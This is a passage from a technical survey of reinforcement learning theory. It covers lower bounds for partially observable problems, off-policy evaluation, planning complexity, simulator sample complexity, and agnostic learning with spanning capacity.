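The lower bounds come from a family of problems in which each episode starts in a visible tree with about S leaves. One particular action at one particular leaf and step leads to the good state of a combination lock with probability ε. In all other cases the learner enters the bad state. Inside the lock, the learner cannot see which state it is in, but it can take a known revealing action, which produces one weakly informative observation and ends the episode without reward.

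To find the right entrance, the learner must test about SAH candidates. The observation that follows the revealing action is one of about O symbols. From the bad state, all symbols are equally likely. From the good state, half of them are slightly more likely and half slightly less, by a proportion of about α, and the learner does not know which half is which. It therefore cannot simply watch one symbol. It has to look for symbols that repeat too often, and this takes about √O/α² observations. Because even the right entrance leads to the good state only with probability ε, the deviation shrinks to αε and the number of observations grows to

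√O / (α²ε²).

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the factor 1/(α²ε²) is a million. Jin and colleagues had earlier found an algorithm whose bound contains only the larger of 1/α² and 1/ε², which is 10,000 here, but the algorithm requires deterministic transitions. The new lower bound rules out such an improvement in general.

The factor S^1.5 comes from replacing the single lock with about S parallel locks. These locks share a combination but produce different distributions of symbols, so the learner must in effect test a distribution over SO symbols, which adds a factor of √S. In MDPs with a visible state, the number of episodes grows only in proportion to S. With 100 states, S^1.5 is 1,000 and S is 100.

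The bounds still leave a gap of S√O in the one-step case and at most A√(SO) in the multi-step case. Chen, Wang and colleagues suspect that the factor A comes from the analysis of the upper bound. They also show that the same family of problems can't close the rest of the gap, because an algorithm designed for that family needs fewer episodes than the general upper bound.

### Why informative actions can cost reward

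The two cases also differ in how regret grows with T. After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. After a billion, they are about 32,000 and a million.

In a one-step revealing POMDP, every observation gives information about the state whatever the learner does, so it can play a promising policy and learn from the same episodes. The multi-step condition requires only that some sequence of actions reveal the state, and that sequence may earn little reward. In the hard family, the revealing action always forfeits the reward, and the actions that earn the reward reveal nothing until the end of the episode. The learner therefore has to use each episode either to gather information or to earn reward.

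Taking the revealing action can mean giving up reward. For example, a doctor may be able to identify a disease only through a test that delays treatment. The revealing action therefore acts like a query in the version of the simulator problem where each query incurs a loss, and regret is of order T^(2/3) for the same reason.

In the hard family, a learner can avoid this rate only by ignoring the revealing action and guessing combinations, which again leads to regret exponential in H. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that √T regret might be achievable if every sequence of m − 1 actions had to reveal the state, but they leave this open.

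### Learning from someone else's episodes

In off-policy evaluation, the learner has to estimate the value of a target policy from a fixed log of episodes that another policy produced. Zhang and Jiang (2025) showed that polynomially many logged episodes are enough in multi-step revealing POMDPs if the logging policy has no memory and the log covers enough actions and histories. They conjectured that the problem becomes intractable if the logging policy has memory. Luo, Zhou and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Revealing After Overwriting* (October 2026).

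The example has a hidden bit, and the final reward equals its value, 0 or 1. At each step before the last, a policy can preserve the bit or reset it to a fresh random value. The target policy always preserves it. The two possible models differ only in how likely the bit is to be 1 after the first action if that action preserves it. The target policy's value is 1/4 under one model and 3/4 under the other.

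The logging policy preserves the bit with probability 1/4 at each step and otherwise resets it. After the first reset, everything the learner can see has the same distribution under both models. Only episodes without any reset contain evidence about which model is true, and they occur with probability 1/4^(H−1). For H = 11, this is about one episode in a million. With 200,000 logged episodes, every method still misses the value by more than 1/8 at least 3/8 of the time under one of the models. In a related family with a continuous range of models, the number of episodes needed for accuracy ε is of order

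4^(H−1) / ε².

Yet the logged observations do reveal the hidden state. The logging policy's memory records which type of action it last used to set the bit, and this record is correlated with the bit. The memory also affects which kind of reset the policy chooses later, which in turn affects the next observation. The product of the strengths of these three links is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.064, so the distribution of the next observation differs by at least 6.4 percentage points between the two values of the hidden bit, however long the horizon is.

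This information does not help because the revealing condition distinguishes two states within one model, while the learner has to distinguish two models. An observation after a reset depends on the bit's earlier value only through the memory of the logging policy. The reset has already erased the trace of the first transition, which is the only place where the models differ. Even giving the learner the exact relation between states and later observations does not help. Luo and colleagues construct a second pair of models that share this relation, and the lower bound is still exponential.

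A learner that could choose its own policy could distinguish the first pair of models by playing the target policy 20 times and checking whether the bit is 1 in at least half of the episodes. This test has an error rate below 2%.

Luo and colleagues also find conditions under which a log is enough. One is that the target policy's future value can be estimated from later observations, correctly after any history and with a moderate increase in variance. Another is that a sensor records the bit before a reset can erase it. If the sensor has an unknown bias, readings from before the reset are not enough by themselves, because the learner cannot separate the bias from the bit. Readings taken after a reset reveal the bias, since the distribution of the fresh bit is known. With a fixed budget for both kinds of reading, the number of episodes needed no longer depends on H.

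### The cost of computation

All the bounds above count episodes and ignore computing time. Optimistic maximum likelihood has to search over all models and policies in every round. Liu and colleagues estimate that a simple implementation takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO, which equals 800 for a problem the size of the corridor with 20 steps.

Part of the difficulty is planning. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Researchers generally believe that some of those problems take more than polynomial time. Later work proved that finding a policy within a constant error of the best is also PSPACE-hard.

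Golowich and colleagues show that observability makes planning much easier, with no restriction on the transitions. In an observable POMDP, the recent past nearly determines the belief. Suppose a planner forgets everything that happened more than L steps ago, assumes that all states were equally likely at that point, and updates its belief from there. The average error then shrinks exponentially with L. A window of about log(SH/ε)/κ⁴ steps is therefore enough, and the planner can treat the contents of the window as the state of an ordinary MDP. Its running time is about

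H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/κ⁴),

where C is a constant. Such a time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of a logarithm. For a problem of size n = 1,000, a quasi-polynomial time of n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 steps, against 10^9 for n³ and about 10^301 for 2^n.

A polynomial-time planner for this class is unlikely to exist. Golowich and colleagues prove that one would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. Under the same assumption, it is not enough for every pair of states to produce clearly different observations, as in the example with the red and blue states.

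Learning adds the problem of exploring states that the learner cannot see. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) solves it with a set of O policies chosen so that any other policy's observation distribution is a linear combination of theirs, with coefficients between −2 and 2. In an observable POMDP, the distribution of observations determines the distribution of hidden states, so the same combination holds for the hidden states. If some policy reaches a hidden state with probability p, then picking one of the O policies at random reaches it with probability at least p/(2O), up to estimation error.

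The learner needs a model to find these policies and needs such policies to estimate the model, so the algorithm alternates between the two. Until exploration is complete, each round adds at least one pair of hidden state and step to those the algorithm visits often enough, so about SH rounds suffice.

This algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, but it also needs quasi-polynomially many episodes, whereas optimistic maximum likelihood needs only polynomially many. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could run in quasi-polynomial time and need only polynomially many episodes.

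In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues extended quasi-polynomial planning to a larger class. They ask how well one can guess the hidden state from a single observation. If some guessing rule is right with probability at least c in every state, their planner runs in time

(AOSH/ε)^(C log(H/ε)/c),

up to constants and a polynomial factor. (They name this property decodability too, though it differs from being decodable from the last m steps.) Over a window of about log(H/ε)/c steps, at least one guess is very probably right. The planner doesn't know which one, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. If it knew that time, it could compute the belief from the actions and observations since then.

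Every κ-observable POMDP has c of at least κ²/9, but c can be positive even when κ is 0. In the corridor, for example, suppose we guess "cell 3" when we see the goal and otherwise pick one of the other cells at random. This guess is right with probability at least 1/3 in every cell. c is also easy to compute with a linear program, while computing κ is NP-hard in the worst case.

In the combination lock, the observation shows the level, so tossing a coin between "good" and "bad" identifies the state correctly half the time, which gives c = 1/2. Planning is therefore quasi-polynomial under the new condition, but learning still takes exponentially many episodes because the coin toss, though useful to a planner that knows the rules, provides no information about which actions are correct.

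## How many samples does it take to learn from a simulator?

For a finite MDP with a visible state, a learner with a simulator needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples to find a policy within ε of the best, up to constants and logarithms. A very simple method achieves this: estimate the transition probabilities by counting, then plan as if the estimates were exact.

In these results, the policy's value must be within ε of the best possible value from every starting state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, for example, values go up to 10, and ε = 0.1 is 1% of that range. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities.

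### Planning in the empirical MDP

The method has three steps:

1. Query the simulator n times for every pair of state and action, which takes SAn samples in total.
2. Estimate the probability of each next state by the fraction of queries that led to it. The result is the empirical MDP.
3. Find the best policy for the empirical MDP.

In the corridor, if 93 of 100 queries about going east in cell 2 return cell 3, the empirical MDP gives that transition a probability of 0.93 instead of the true 0.9.

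A short argument limits the damage such errors can do. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V*(s) be the value of the best action in s. Write Q̂ and V̂ for the same quantities in the empirical MDP. The Bellman equation holds in both:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V* over the true next states)

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V̂ over the sampled next states)

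Let e be the largest difference between Q̂ and Q*. It has two causes. The sampled next states may be unrepresentative, and V̂ differs from V*. The second cause contributes at most γe, so

e ≤ γ × (sampling error in the average of V*) + γe,

and therefore e is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the sampling error.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n samples can stray from its mean, given the range of the samples. Since V* lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), we get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

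e ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2SA/δ) / (2n)).

Reaching e = ε thus takes about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair, before constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is a million samples per pair. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020) use a bound of this form as a first step in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* and call it crude. The bound has one more factor of 1/(1 − γ) than necessary. It also limits the error in the estimated values, not the loss from acting on them. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value can lose more than that error, because it may repeat the mistake at every step.

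### Why one factor of the horizon disappears

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) removed the extra factor for estimating Q*. Its proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the variance of the samples as well as their range. If V* has standard deviation σ over the next states, the sampling error with n samples is about σ/√n, plus a term that shrinks faster.

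For a single transition, σ can be of the same order as the full range of values. But it cannot be that large at every step. If one transition decides between the best and the worst possible future, nothing uncertain remains for later transitions to decide. The law of total variance makes this exact. Under any fixed policy,

variance of the total discounted reward = γ²E[σ₀²] + γ⁴E[σ₁²] + γ⁶E[σ₂²] + …,

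where σₜ² is the variance in value that comes from the transition at step t. The total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the left side is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, the variances add up to at most 100. If they are spread evenly over an effective horizon of ten steps, each is about 10, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.2. The sampling errors over the ten steps then add up to about 32/√n, compared with 100/√n in the naive argument, where the standard deviation could be 10 at every step. Reaching ε = 0.1 therefore takes about 100,000 samples per pair instead of a million.

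In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total error of order 1/√((1 − γ)³n), and hence 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per pair. An MDP with S = 100 and A = 10 has 1,000 pairs, so the total is

1,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 10⁸

samples before constants and logarithms. With the constants that Azar and colleagues give, estimating Q* to this accuracy with 95% confidence takes about 84 billion.

### Good values from a bad model

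An MDP with S states and A actions has S²A transition probabilities, but the number of samples needed to find a good policy grows only in proportion to SA. In a large MDP, the learner can therefore find a good policy even though its estimates of the individual probabilities are poor.

Planning needs only the average value of the next state, which can be estimated accurately even when the distribution over next states can't. Suppose there are a million states, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 as before, and some action leads to each state with equal probability. After 100,000 queries of that action, at least 90% of the states have never appeared, so the total variation distance between the empirical and true distributions is at least 0.9, where the maximum is 1. But if half the states have value 10 and the other half have value 0, the average over the same 100,000 samples has a standard error of only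 0.016.

With 100 states, the 10⁸ samples far exceed the 100,000 transition probabilities, so the learner also gets a good model. Agarwal and colleagues note that the sample count falls below S²A only if ε² is at least 1/((1 − γ)³S). At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this requires at least 100,000 states.

The argument works because V* does not depend on the samples. A function chosen after seeing the data could assign 10 to every state that appeared and 0 to the rest. Its average over the samples would be 10, while its true average would be at most 1. The empirical MDP's value function V̂ and best policy do depend on the data, so a proof about the policy has to rule out this kind of overfitting. One way is to require accurate averages for every possible function, but that takes on the order of S²A samples.

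### Why fewer samples are not enough

Azar and colleagues prove their lower bound with a family of MDPs that have three layers:

- The first layer consists of states with several actions each. Every action leads with certainty to its own state in the second layer.
- A state in the second layer pays 1 per step. The process stays there with probability p and otherwise falls into the third layer.
- A state in the third layer pays nothing, and the process never leaves it.

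An action in the first layer has value γ/(1 − γp), so estimating its value means estimating p. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof compares p = 0.9630 with p = 0.9674. The values are 6.75 and 6.96, which differ by more than 2ε, so no single estimate is within ε of both.

The horizon enters this comparison in two ways. A small change in p affects every later step, and the value changes about 1/(1 − γ)² times as much as p does. The learner must therefore detect a difference in p of order (1 − γ)²ε. Each sample shows only whether the process stayed or fell, which has a variance of order 1 − γ because falls are rare. The number of samples needed is the variance divided by the square of the difference,

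(1 − γ) / ((1 − γ)²ε)² = 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

up to constants. With the numbers above, it is about 1,900 for each second-layer state. These MDPs also show that the variance argument cannot be improved, because a fall costs about 1/(1 − γ) and happens with probability of order 1 − γ, so every step contributes a variance of order 1/(1 − γ).

Azar and colleagues state a bound with an additional factor of log(SA/δ) to cover all state-action pairs and include the confidence level. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) found gaps in how a longer 2013 version of the paper proves this step. That proof assumes that only samples from a pair's own second-layer state give information about the pair's value. But in the two MDPs it compares, all these states have the same p, so a learner could pool their samples. The 2012 proof makes the same assumption.

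Zurek and Chen cite a 2020 lower bound by Feng and colleagues of SA log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²), which holds even for learners that choose each query based on earlier answers. That bound established the rate except for the factor log(SA), which still lacked a proof.

Zurek and Chen supply one with a different family of MDPs, in which the task is to find a good policy. Every state except one pays 1 per step, and an action determines only the probability of staying in the current state. Leaving means falling into the one state that pays nothing, forever. With γ = 0.9, a typical member of the family looks like this:

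| Action | Probability of staying | Value of always choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1, in every paying state | 0.905 | 5.39 |
| One special action in one state | 0.910 | 5.52 |
| All other actions | 0.900 | 5.26 |

The special action could be any of (S − 1)(A − 1) candidates. Pooling samples across candidates does not help, since only samples of the special action differ from the ordinary ones. With so many candidates, some ordinary action is likely to look special by chance unless the learner takes more samples of each, and these extra samples account for the factor log(SA).

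This bound applies to oblivious sampling, in which the learner fixes the number of queries for each pair before seeing any answers. An adaptive learner could stop querying actions that already look poor, a strategy known to remove the logarithm of the number of arms in bandits. There is therefore still a gap between log(1/δ) and log(SA/δ) for adaptive learners, which is a factor of about 3 with 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05.

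### From accurate values to good policies

The 2013 version of Azar and colleagues' paper extended the upper bound from values to policies, but only for very small ε. Later work widened the range of ε. The table uses a comparison from *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) and adds the numbers for S = 100, A = 10 and γ = 0.9. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

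| Result | Largest ε covered | Minimum number of samples | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013 | 1/√((1 − γ)S) | S²A/(1 − γ)² | ε up to 0.32, from 10 million samples |
| Sidford and colleagues, 2018 | 1 | SA/(1 − γ)³ | ε up to 1, from 1 million samples |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 1/√(1 − γ) | SA/(1 − γ)² | ε up to 3.2, from 100,000 samples |
| Li and colleagues | 1/(1 − γ) | SA/(1 − γ) | ε up to 10, from 10,000 samples |

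All four results give the same rate, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), each within its own range of ε. The range matters when data are scarce. With 50,000 samples in the example, the rate implies a policy within about 4.5 of the best, on a scale where values reach 10, and only the last result covers an error that large. Extending the range further would not be useful, because every policy is within 1/(1 − γ) of the best.

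Sidford and colleagues used a more complicated algorithm that controls the variance of its estimates as it runs. Agarwal and colleagues returned to the plain method and showed that any accurate planner works for the third step. Their proof deals with the overfitting problem by changing the empirical MDP at one state s. They make s absorbing, which means the process never leaves it, and set its reward so that its value is a chosen number u. The changed MDP's value function does not depend on samples from s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to it. If u equals V̂(s), the changed MDP has the same value function as the original empirical MDP.

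The samples from s therefore affect the value function only through a single number. This number is not known in advance, but the crude bound confines it to an interval around V*(s). Agarwal and colleagues place 1/(1 − γ)² evenly spaced values of u in the interval (100 values when γ = 0.9), apply Bernstein's inequality to each, and use the one closest to V̂(s). The bound contains a logarithm of 1/(1 − γ) because the probability of failure has to account for all these values.

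Another difficulty kept the theory from covering smaller sample sizes. The variance argument applies to errors summed along trajectories of the true MDP, but the proof has to sum them along trajectories of the empirical one. Chen and colleagues explain the solution for the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. The difference between the two sums is itself an error in estimating a value, for a problem whose reward at each state is the standard deviation σ. The same argument can therefore be applied to this new problem, leaving a smaller difference, and then repeated. Each round multiplies the remaining error by about √(2/((1 − γ)n)), ignoring logarithms. With γ = 0.9 and n = 1,000 samples per pair, this factor is 0.14. The argument works once n exceeds a multiple of 1/(1 − γ), which is why the last row of the table needs so few samples.

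Li and colleagues' proof for policies required a small change to the method. One version adds a little random noise to the rewards before planning, which breaks ties and makes the empirical MDP's best policy clearly better than all others. Another uses a more conservative planner. In 2025, Zurek and Chen showed that the unmodified method also works over the whole range, though their bound includes the cube of a logarithm.

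For problems with a fixed horizon H, where the rules may change from step to step, Li and colleagues show that the plain method needs about SAH⁴/ε² samples at any accuracy. Good online algorithms need the same number of transitions when ε is small. So in the worst case, a simulator saves few samples in a finite MDP with no further structure. It helps more when there are too many states to sample them all.

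### Two points instead of a grid

In November 2026, Zurek and Chen removed the remaining logarithms for the plain method. They prove that

SA log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples are enough for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ). This agrees with their lower bound up to a constant, so it settles the question for oblivious sampling.

Their proof also makes one state absorbing, but it needs only two values of u for each pair, where Agarwal and colleagues used a whole grid. Fix a pair (s, a), and suppose that a is the action the empirical MDP's best policy takes in s. (If it is not, deleting the action leaves V̂ unchanged, so V̂ does not depend on the samples from this pair.) Let V_u be the value function when s is absorbing with value u. Define two functions of u:

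φ(u) = (u − r)/γ − (average of V_u over the true next states)

φ̂(u) = (u − r)/γ − (average of V_u over the sampled next states)

Here r is the reward for the pair. Each function is a Bellman residual, the amount by which u fails to satisfy the Bellman equation for the pair. At u = V̂(s), the equation holds in the empirical MDP, so φ̂ is 0. The value of φ there then equals the sampling error in the average of V̂, which is the quantity the proof has to bound.

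Both functions are strictly increasing. If u rises by 1, the value of every other state rises by at most 1, so the average also rises by at most 1, while u/γ rises by more than 1. The rest of the argument is as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance τ slightly larger than the sampling error that Bernstein's inequality allows.
2. Take the two points at which φ equals −τ and τ. They do not depend on the samples from (s, a), so Bernstein's inequality applies at both.
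3. With high probability, φ̂ differs from φ by less than τ at these points. It is therefore negative at the lower one and positive at the upper one.
4. Since φ̂ is increasing, the point where it equals 0, which is V̂(s), lies between them.
5. Since φ is increasing too, its value at V̂(s) lies between −τ and τ.

The sampling error is thus at most τ. The learner cannot compute the two points, because φ depends on the true transition probabilities, but the proof only requires that they exist. Most of the technical work is in choosing τ, because the variance of V_u changes with u. Zurek and Chen show that this variance changes little between two points whose residuals are close.

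The practical gain in the discounted case is modest. With γ = 0.999, the grid has a million points per state, which roughly doubles the logarithm for an MDP with 1,000 state-action pairs. The constants matter far more. For S = 100, A = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, Zurek and Chen's theorems imply that between about 11,000 and 1.7 trillion samples are needed, so the bounds differ by a factor of about 150 million even though they grow in the same way.

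### Average reward

Removing 1/(1 − γ) from the logarithm is more important when the objective is long-run average reward per step, without discounting. This setting has no effective horizon, and the difficulty depends on how much the starting state matters.

The bias of a state is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from that state, above the long-run average. The bias span B is the difference between the largest and the smallest bias. For example, suppose the walker in the visible corridor never stops. The best policy earns 0.47 per step on average. Starting in cell 3 instead of cell 1 earns the walker about 1.1 more in total, however long it walks. This is the largest difference between any two cells, so the bias span is about 1.1.

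Zurek and Chen prove that finding a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best takes about

SAB log(SA/δ) / ε²

samples when B is at least 1, again up to constants and for oblivious sampling. The upper bound requires that every state be reachable from every other, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good. With S = 100, A = 10, B = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10⁸ before constants and logarithms, the same as in the discounted example. This is no coincidence. If we measure the discounted error per step, by multiplying it by 1 − γ, the discounted rate becomes SA/((1 − γ)ε²), and B takes the place of the effective horizon.

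The method that achieves this bound plans in the empirical MDP with a discount factor close to 1. The effective horizon has to be about B/ε, or 1,000 steps in the example, to approximate the average reward within ε. With this horizon, the ordinary discounted bound would be SAB/ε³, or 10¹⁰ samples. A sharper bound replaces one factor of the horizon with the span of the values, which reduces the total to SAB/ε². This bound used to include a logarithm of the horizon, which grows as ε shrinks, but the new proof removes it.

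The learner has to know an upper bound on B to choose the discount factor. Zurek and Chen also analyse planning in the empirical MDP without discounting, which doesn't require this knowledge. The bound then contains the diameter instead of B. The diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states furthest apart, using the best policy for that trip, and it is never smaller than the bias span. In the corridor it is 3.6. Their lower bound is in terms of the diameter, and its hard examples have a bias span of the same order, so each method is optimal for its own measure of difficulty.

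### When the task is to reach a goal

The plain method can also fail when the objective changes. In a stochastic shortest path problem, every action has a cost, and the objective is to reach a goal state at the lowest expected total cost. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with a simulator.

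Learning is difficult here because a policy may never reach the goal. Suppose the only way out of a room is a door that opens once in 1,000 attempts. After 500 queries, there is a 61% chance that the learner has never seen it open. If it hasn't, the goal is unreachable in the empirical MDP and every policy has infinite cost, so planning gives no useful answer.

Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore plan optimistically, using the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data, under which the goal is reachable. Their algorithm starts with a guess for the largest optimal cost from any state, collects enough samples for that guess, and doubles the guess if the resulting plan has a higher cost.

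If every action costs at least c, and the optimal expected cost from every state is at most C, an optimal policy takes at most C/c steps on average. This ratio plays the role of the effective horizon, but the learner does not know it in advance. For small ε, the algorithm needs about

C³ΓSA / (cε²)

samples up to logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. A simpler analysis without variance arguments would give C/c times as many. Γ can be as large as S + 1, in which case this bound grows like S²A, unlike the bound for discounted problems.

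If some actions have zero cost, c is 0 and the bound is infinite. The lowest-cost policy may then take zero-cost actions forever and never reach the goal. For this case, Tarbouriech and colleagues compare the learner only with policies whose expected time to reach the goal is within a fixed multiple of the shortest possible, and the number of samples grows like 1/ε³.

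## What can be learned with a simulator but not by playing episodes?

When there are too many states to sample them all, a learner with a simulator can need exponentially fewer samples than one that plays episodes. For example, if each state is a camera image, a learner that plays episodes may never see the same state twice, and a bound proportional to the number of states S is useless.

The learner then needs prior knowledge that links different states, such as a class Π of candidate policies or a class of candidate value functions. In agnostic learning, the learner is given Π and has to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in Π, whether or not Π contains the best policy overall. Total rewards below lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

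In supervised learning, every labelled example can be used to test every rule in the class, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Episodes are less reusable, because once two policies choose different actions, the rest of an episode played with one provides little information about the other.

### One tree tests every policy

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, showed how to recover this reuse with a simulator. Their method samples trajectory trees:

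1. Put a start state at the root.
2. Query the simulator once for each action in that state. Each answer becomes a branch, labelled with the reward and leading to the next state.
3. Do the same from every new state, until the tree is H steps deep.
4. To test a policy, start at the root, follow the branch for the action the policy chooses in each state, and add up the rewards.
5. Sample m such trees independently, and estimate the value of each policy by its average total over the trees.

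Every branch is a random draw from the true transition probabilities, so a policy's total reward on one tree has the same distribution as its total in a real episode. The same m trees therefore estimate every policy's expected total reward, each as accurately as m episodes of that policy would. Estimates for different policies share branches, so their errors are correlated, but the chance that any of them is far off is still at most the sum of the individual chances.

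If a problem has ten steps, two actions (0 and 1) and a million possible states at each step, the class of policies that take action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else has 10 million members. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,000 trees are enough to estimate all their values within 0.05, with 95% confidence, so the policy with the highest estimate is within 0.1 of the best in the class. Each tree takes 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 queries, for a total of about 8 million. Testing each policy separately to the same accuracy would take 40 billion episodes.

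The number of trees grows with log|Π| and does not depend on the number of states, which Kearns and colleagues allow to be infinite. They also treat infinite policy classes, using a generalisation of the VC dimension. But the size of each tree grows like A^H. Kearns and colleagues point out that a learner that searches the policy class step by step, for example by gradient ascent, can grow only the branches its candidate policies use. The number of branches then grows with the number of search steps instead of exponentially with H.

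### Spanning capacity

Most of the branches in the example are unnecessary. No policy in the class takes action 1 twice, so none reaches the branches that follow a second action 1. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) modifies the method to query a state-action pair only if some policy in the class reaches it in the tree sampled so far.

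To count the pairs that remain, imagine that the simulator draws one next state and one reward for every state-action pair in advance. The result is a deterministic MDP, and a tree is the part of it that the policies in Π can reach. Jia and colleagues therefore define the spanning capacity of a policy class as

C(Π) is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π reach at step h of M, over all steps h and deterministic MDPs M.

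The maximum covers all deterministic MDPs with the given states, actions and horizon, so C(Π) depends on the policy class but not on the environment. A tree needs at most H × C(Π) queries.

The class Π of policies that take action 0 in all but one special state has C(Π) = H + 1, because it produces at most H + 1 different trajectories in a deterministic MDP. Always taking action 0 produces one fixed path. A policy whose special state is not on this path follows it to the end. A policy whose special state is on the path at step j deviates there, then takes action 0 for the rest of the episode because it has already made its one deviation. There are H possible values of j, so these deviations add at most H trajectories to the fixed path.

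With H = 10, the policies reach at most h + 1 pairs at step h, so a tree needs at most 2 + 3 + … + 11 = 65 queries instead of 2,046. The total for 4,000 trees falls from 8 million to 260,000.

| Policy class | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|
| Any class, when H = 1 | At most A |
| Action 1 in one state, action 0 elsewhere | H + 1 |
| Action 1 in up to ℓ states, action 0 elsewhere | Of order H^ℓ |
| Every fixed sequence of actions | A^H, if there are enough states |
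| All policies | At most the smaller of A^H and SA |

Spanning capacity is never larger than the number of policies, since each policy reaches one pair per step.

### Matching bounds for the simulator

Jia and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the number of queries a learner needs in the worst case satisfies

C(Π) log(1/δ) / ε² ≤ queries ≤ H × C(Π) log(|Π|/δ) / ε².

The upper bound comes from multiplying the number of trees by the size of a tree. The lower bound comes from a case where the problem becomes a bandit. In this case, the MDP is the deterministic one in which Π reaches C(Π) different pairs at a single step, and rewards occur only at those pairs. Each policy in Π reaches exactly one of them, and a query gives information about at most one, so finding a good policy amounts to finding a good arm among C(Π), and the earlier bandit bound applies. Knowing all the transition probabilities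 would not help the learner, because only the rewards are unknown.

Spanning capacity therefore plays much the same role in learning with a simulator as the VC dimension plays in supervised learning, though the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H log|Π|. The same bounds hold for a local simulator, because the trees extend only from states that the learner has already reached, and the lower bound holds even for a full simulator.

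Online learners can achieve the same bounds if transitions are deterministic, because they can return to any state by replaying the actions that led there. With random transitions, replaying the actions may lead somewhere else.

### A class that online learners cannot handle

Jia and colleagues use this difference to construct a policy class with small spanning capacity that is very hard to learn online. Each episode starts in one of 4^H combination locks, chosen at random, and every lock has its own states. With H = 30, there are about 10^18 locks, so an online learner has to play about a billion episodes before it is likely to start in the same lock twice.

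Each lock has two states at every step after the first. Each policy in the class takes action 0 almost everywhere and is active (takes action 1 at least once) in roughly a fraction ε of the locks. In the locks where the best policy in the class is active, one of the two states at each step is good and the other is bad, as in the earlier combination lock. Following that policy throughout earns a final reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and any departure lowers the probability to 1/2. In all other locks, the next state and the final reward are fair coin flips whatever the learner does.

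Which state is good varies at random from lock to lock. On a first visit, the sequence of states therefore looks like coin flips even in a lock that matters, and only the final reward carries information. The policies active in a given lock all play different action sequences there. An episode plays one sequence in one lock, so it tests at most one of those policies.

The class has about 1/ε^ℓ policies, where ℓ is a whole number that one can choose, and an online learner needs at least on the order of

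min(1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3))

episodes. The spanning capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2), because Jia and colleagues choose the locks in which each policy is active so that no large group of policies shares ℓ active locks. A deterministic MDP may string together states from many locks, but few policies can deviate in ℓ of them along one path. The proof that such a choice exists picks the active locks at random, and nobody has yet given an explicit construction.

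When ε = 2^(−√H) and ℓ = √H, the simulator bound is 2 to a power of order √H log H, while an online learner needs a number of episodes that is 2 to a power of order H. Therefore, no polynomial in C(Π), H and 1/ε can bound the number of online episodes.

Learning with the simulator takes even fewer queries on these problems than the general bound implies. Each lock has at most two states and two actions per step, so one trajectory tree tests every policy on that lock with at most 4H queries. The proof of the online bound assumes a horizon of at least 100,000 steps, which makes the numbers very large. For H = 100,000, ε = 10^(−8) and ℓ = 10, finding a policy within ε/16 of the best takes fewer than 10^27 queries with trajectory trees and at least 10^77 episodes online.

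### The sunflower condition

The policies with a single deviation also have small spanning capacity, but they are easy to learn online, even though they may number in the millions. The learner can play a random policy from a core of H + 1: one that always takes action 0, and one for each step that takes action 1 in every state at that step and action 0 at all others. A policy in the class takes action 1 at most once in any trajectory, so some core policy would have chosen the same actions. The learner can therefore use the same core episodes to evaluate the whole class, by weighting each matching episode to correct for how rarely the core produces it. With H = 10, a random core policy produces the required actions with probability at least 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 if each action is chosen at random.

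The sunflower condition generalises this idea. A class is a (K, D)-sunflower if there are K core policies and, for every policy π in the class, a set of at most D special states such that, on any stretch of an episode that enters none of these states after its start, π chooses the same actions as some core policy. For example, a policy that takes action 1 in two states may do so at steps 3 and 7, which no core policy does. If those two states are its special states, cutting the episode at them gives pieces that each match a core policy. In general, the class with up to ℓ deviations is an (H + 1, ℓ)-sunflower.

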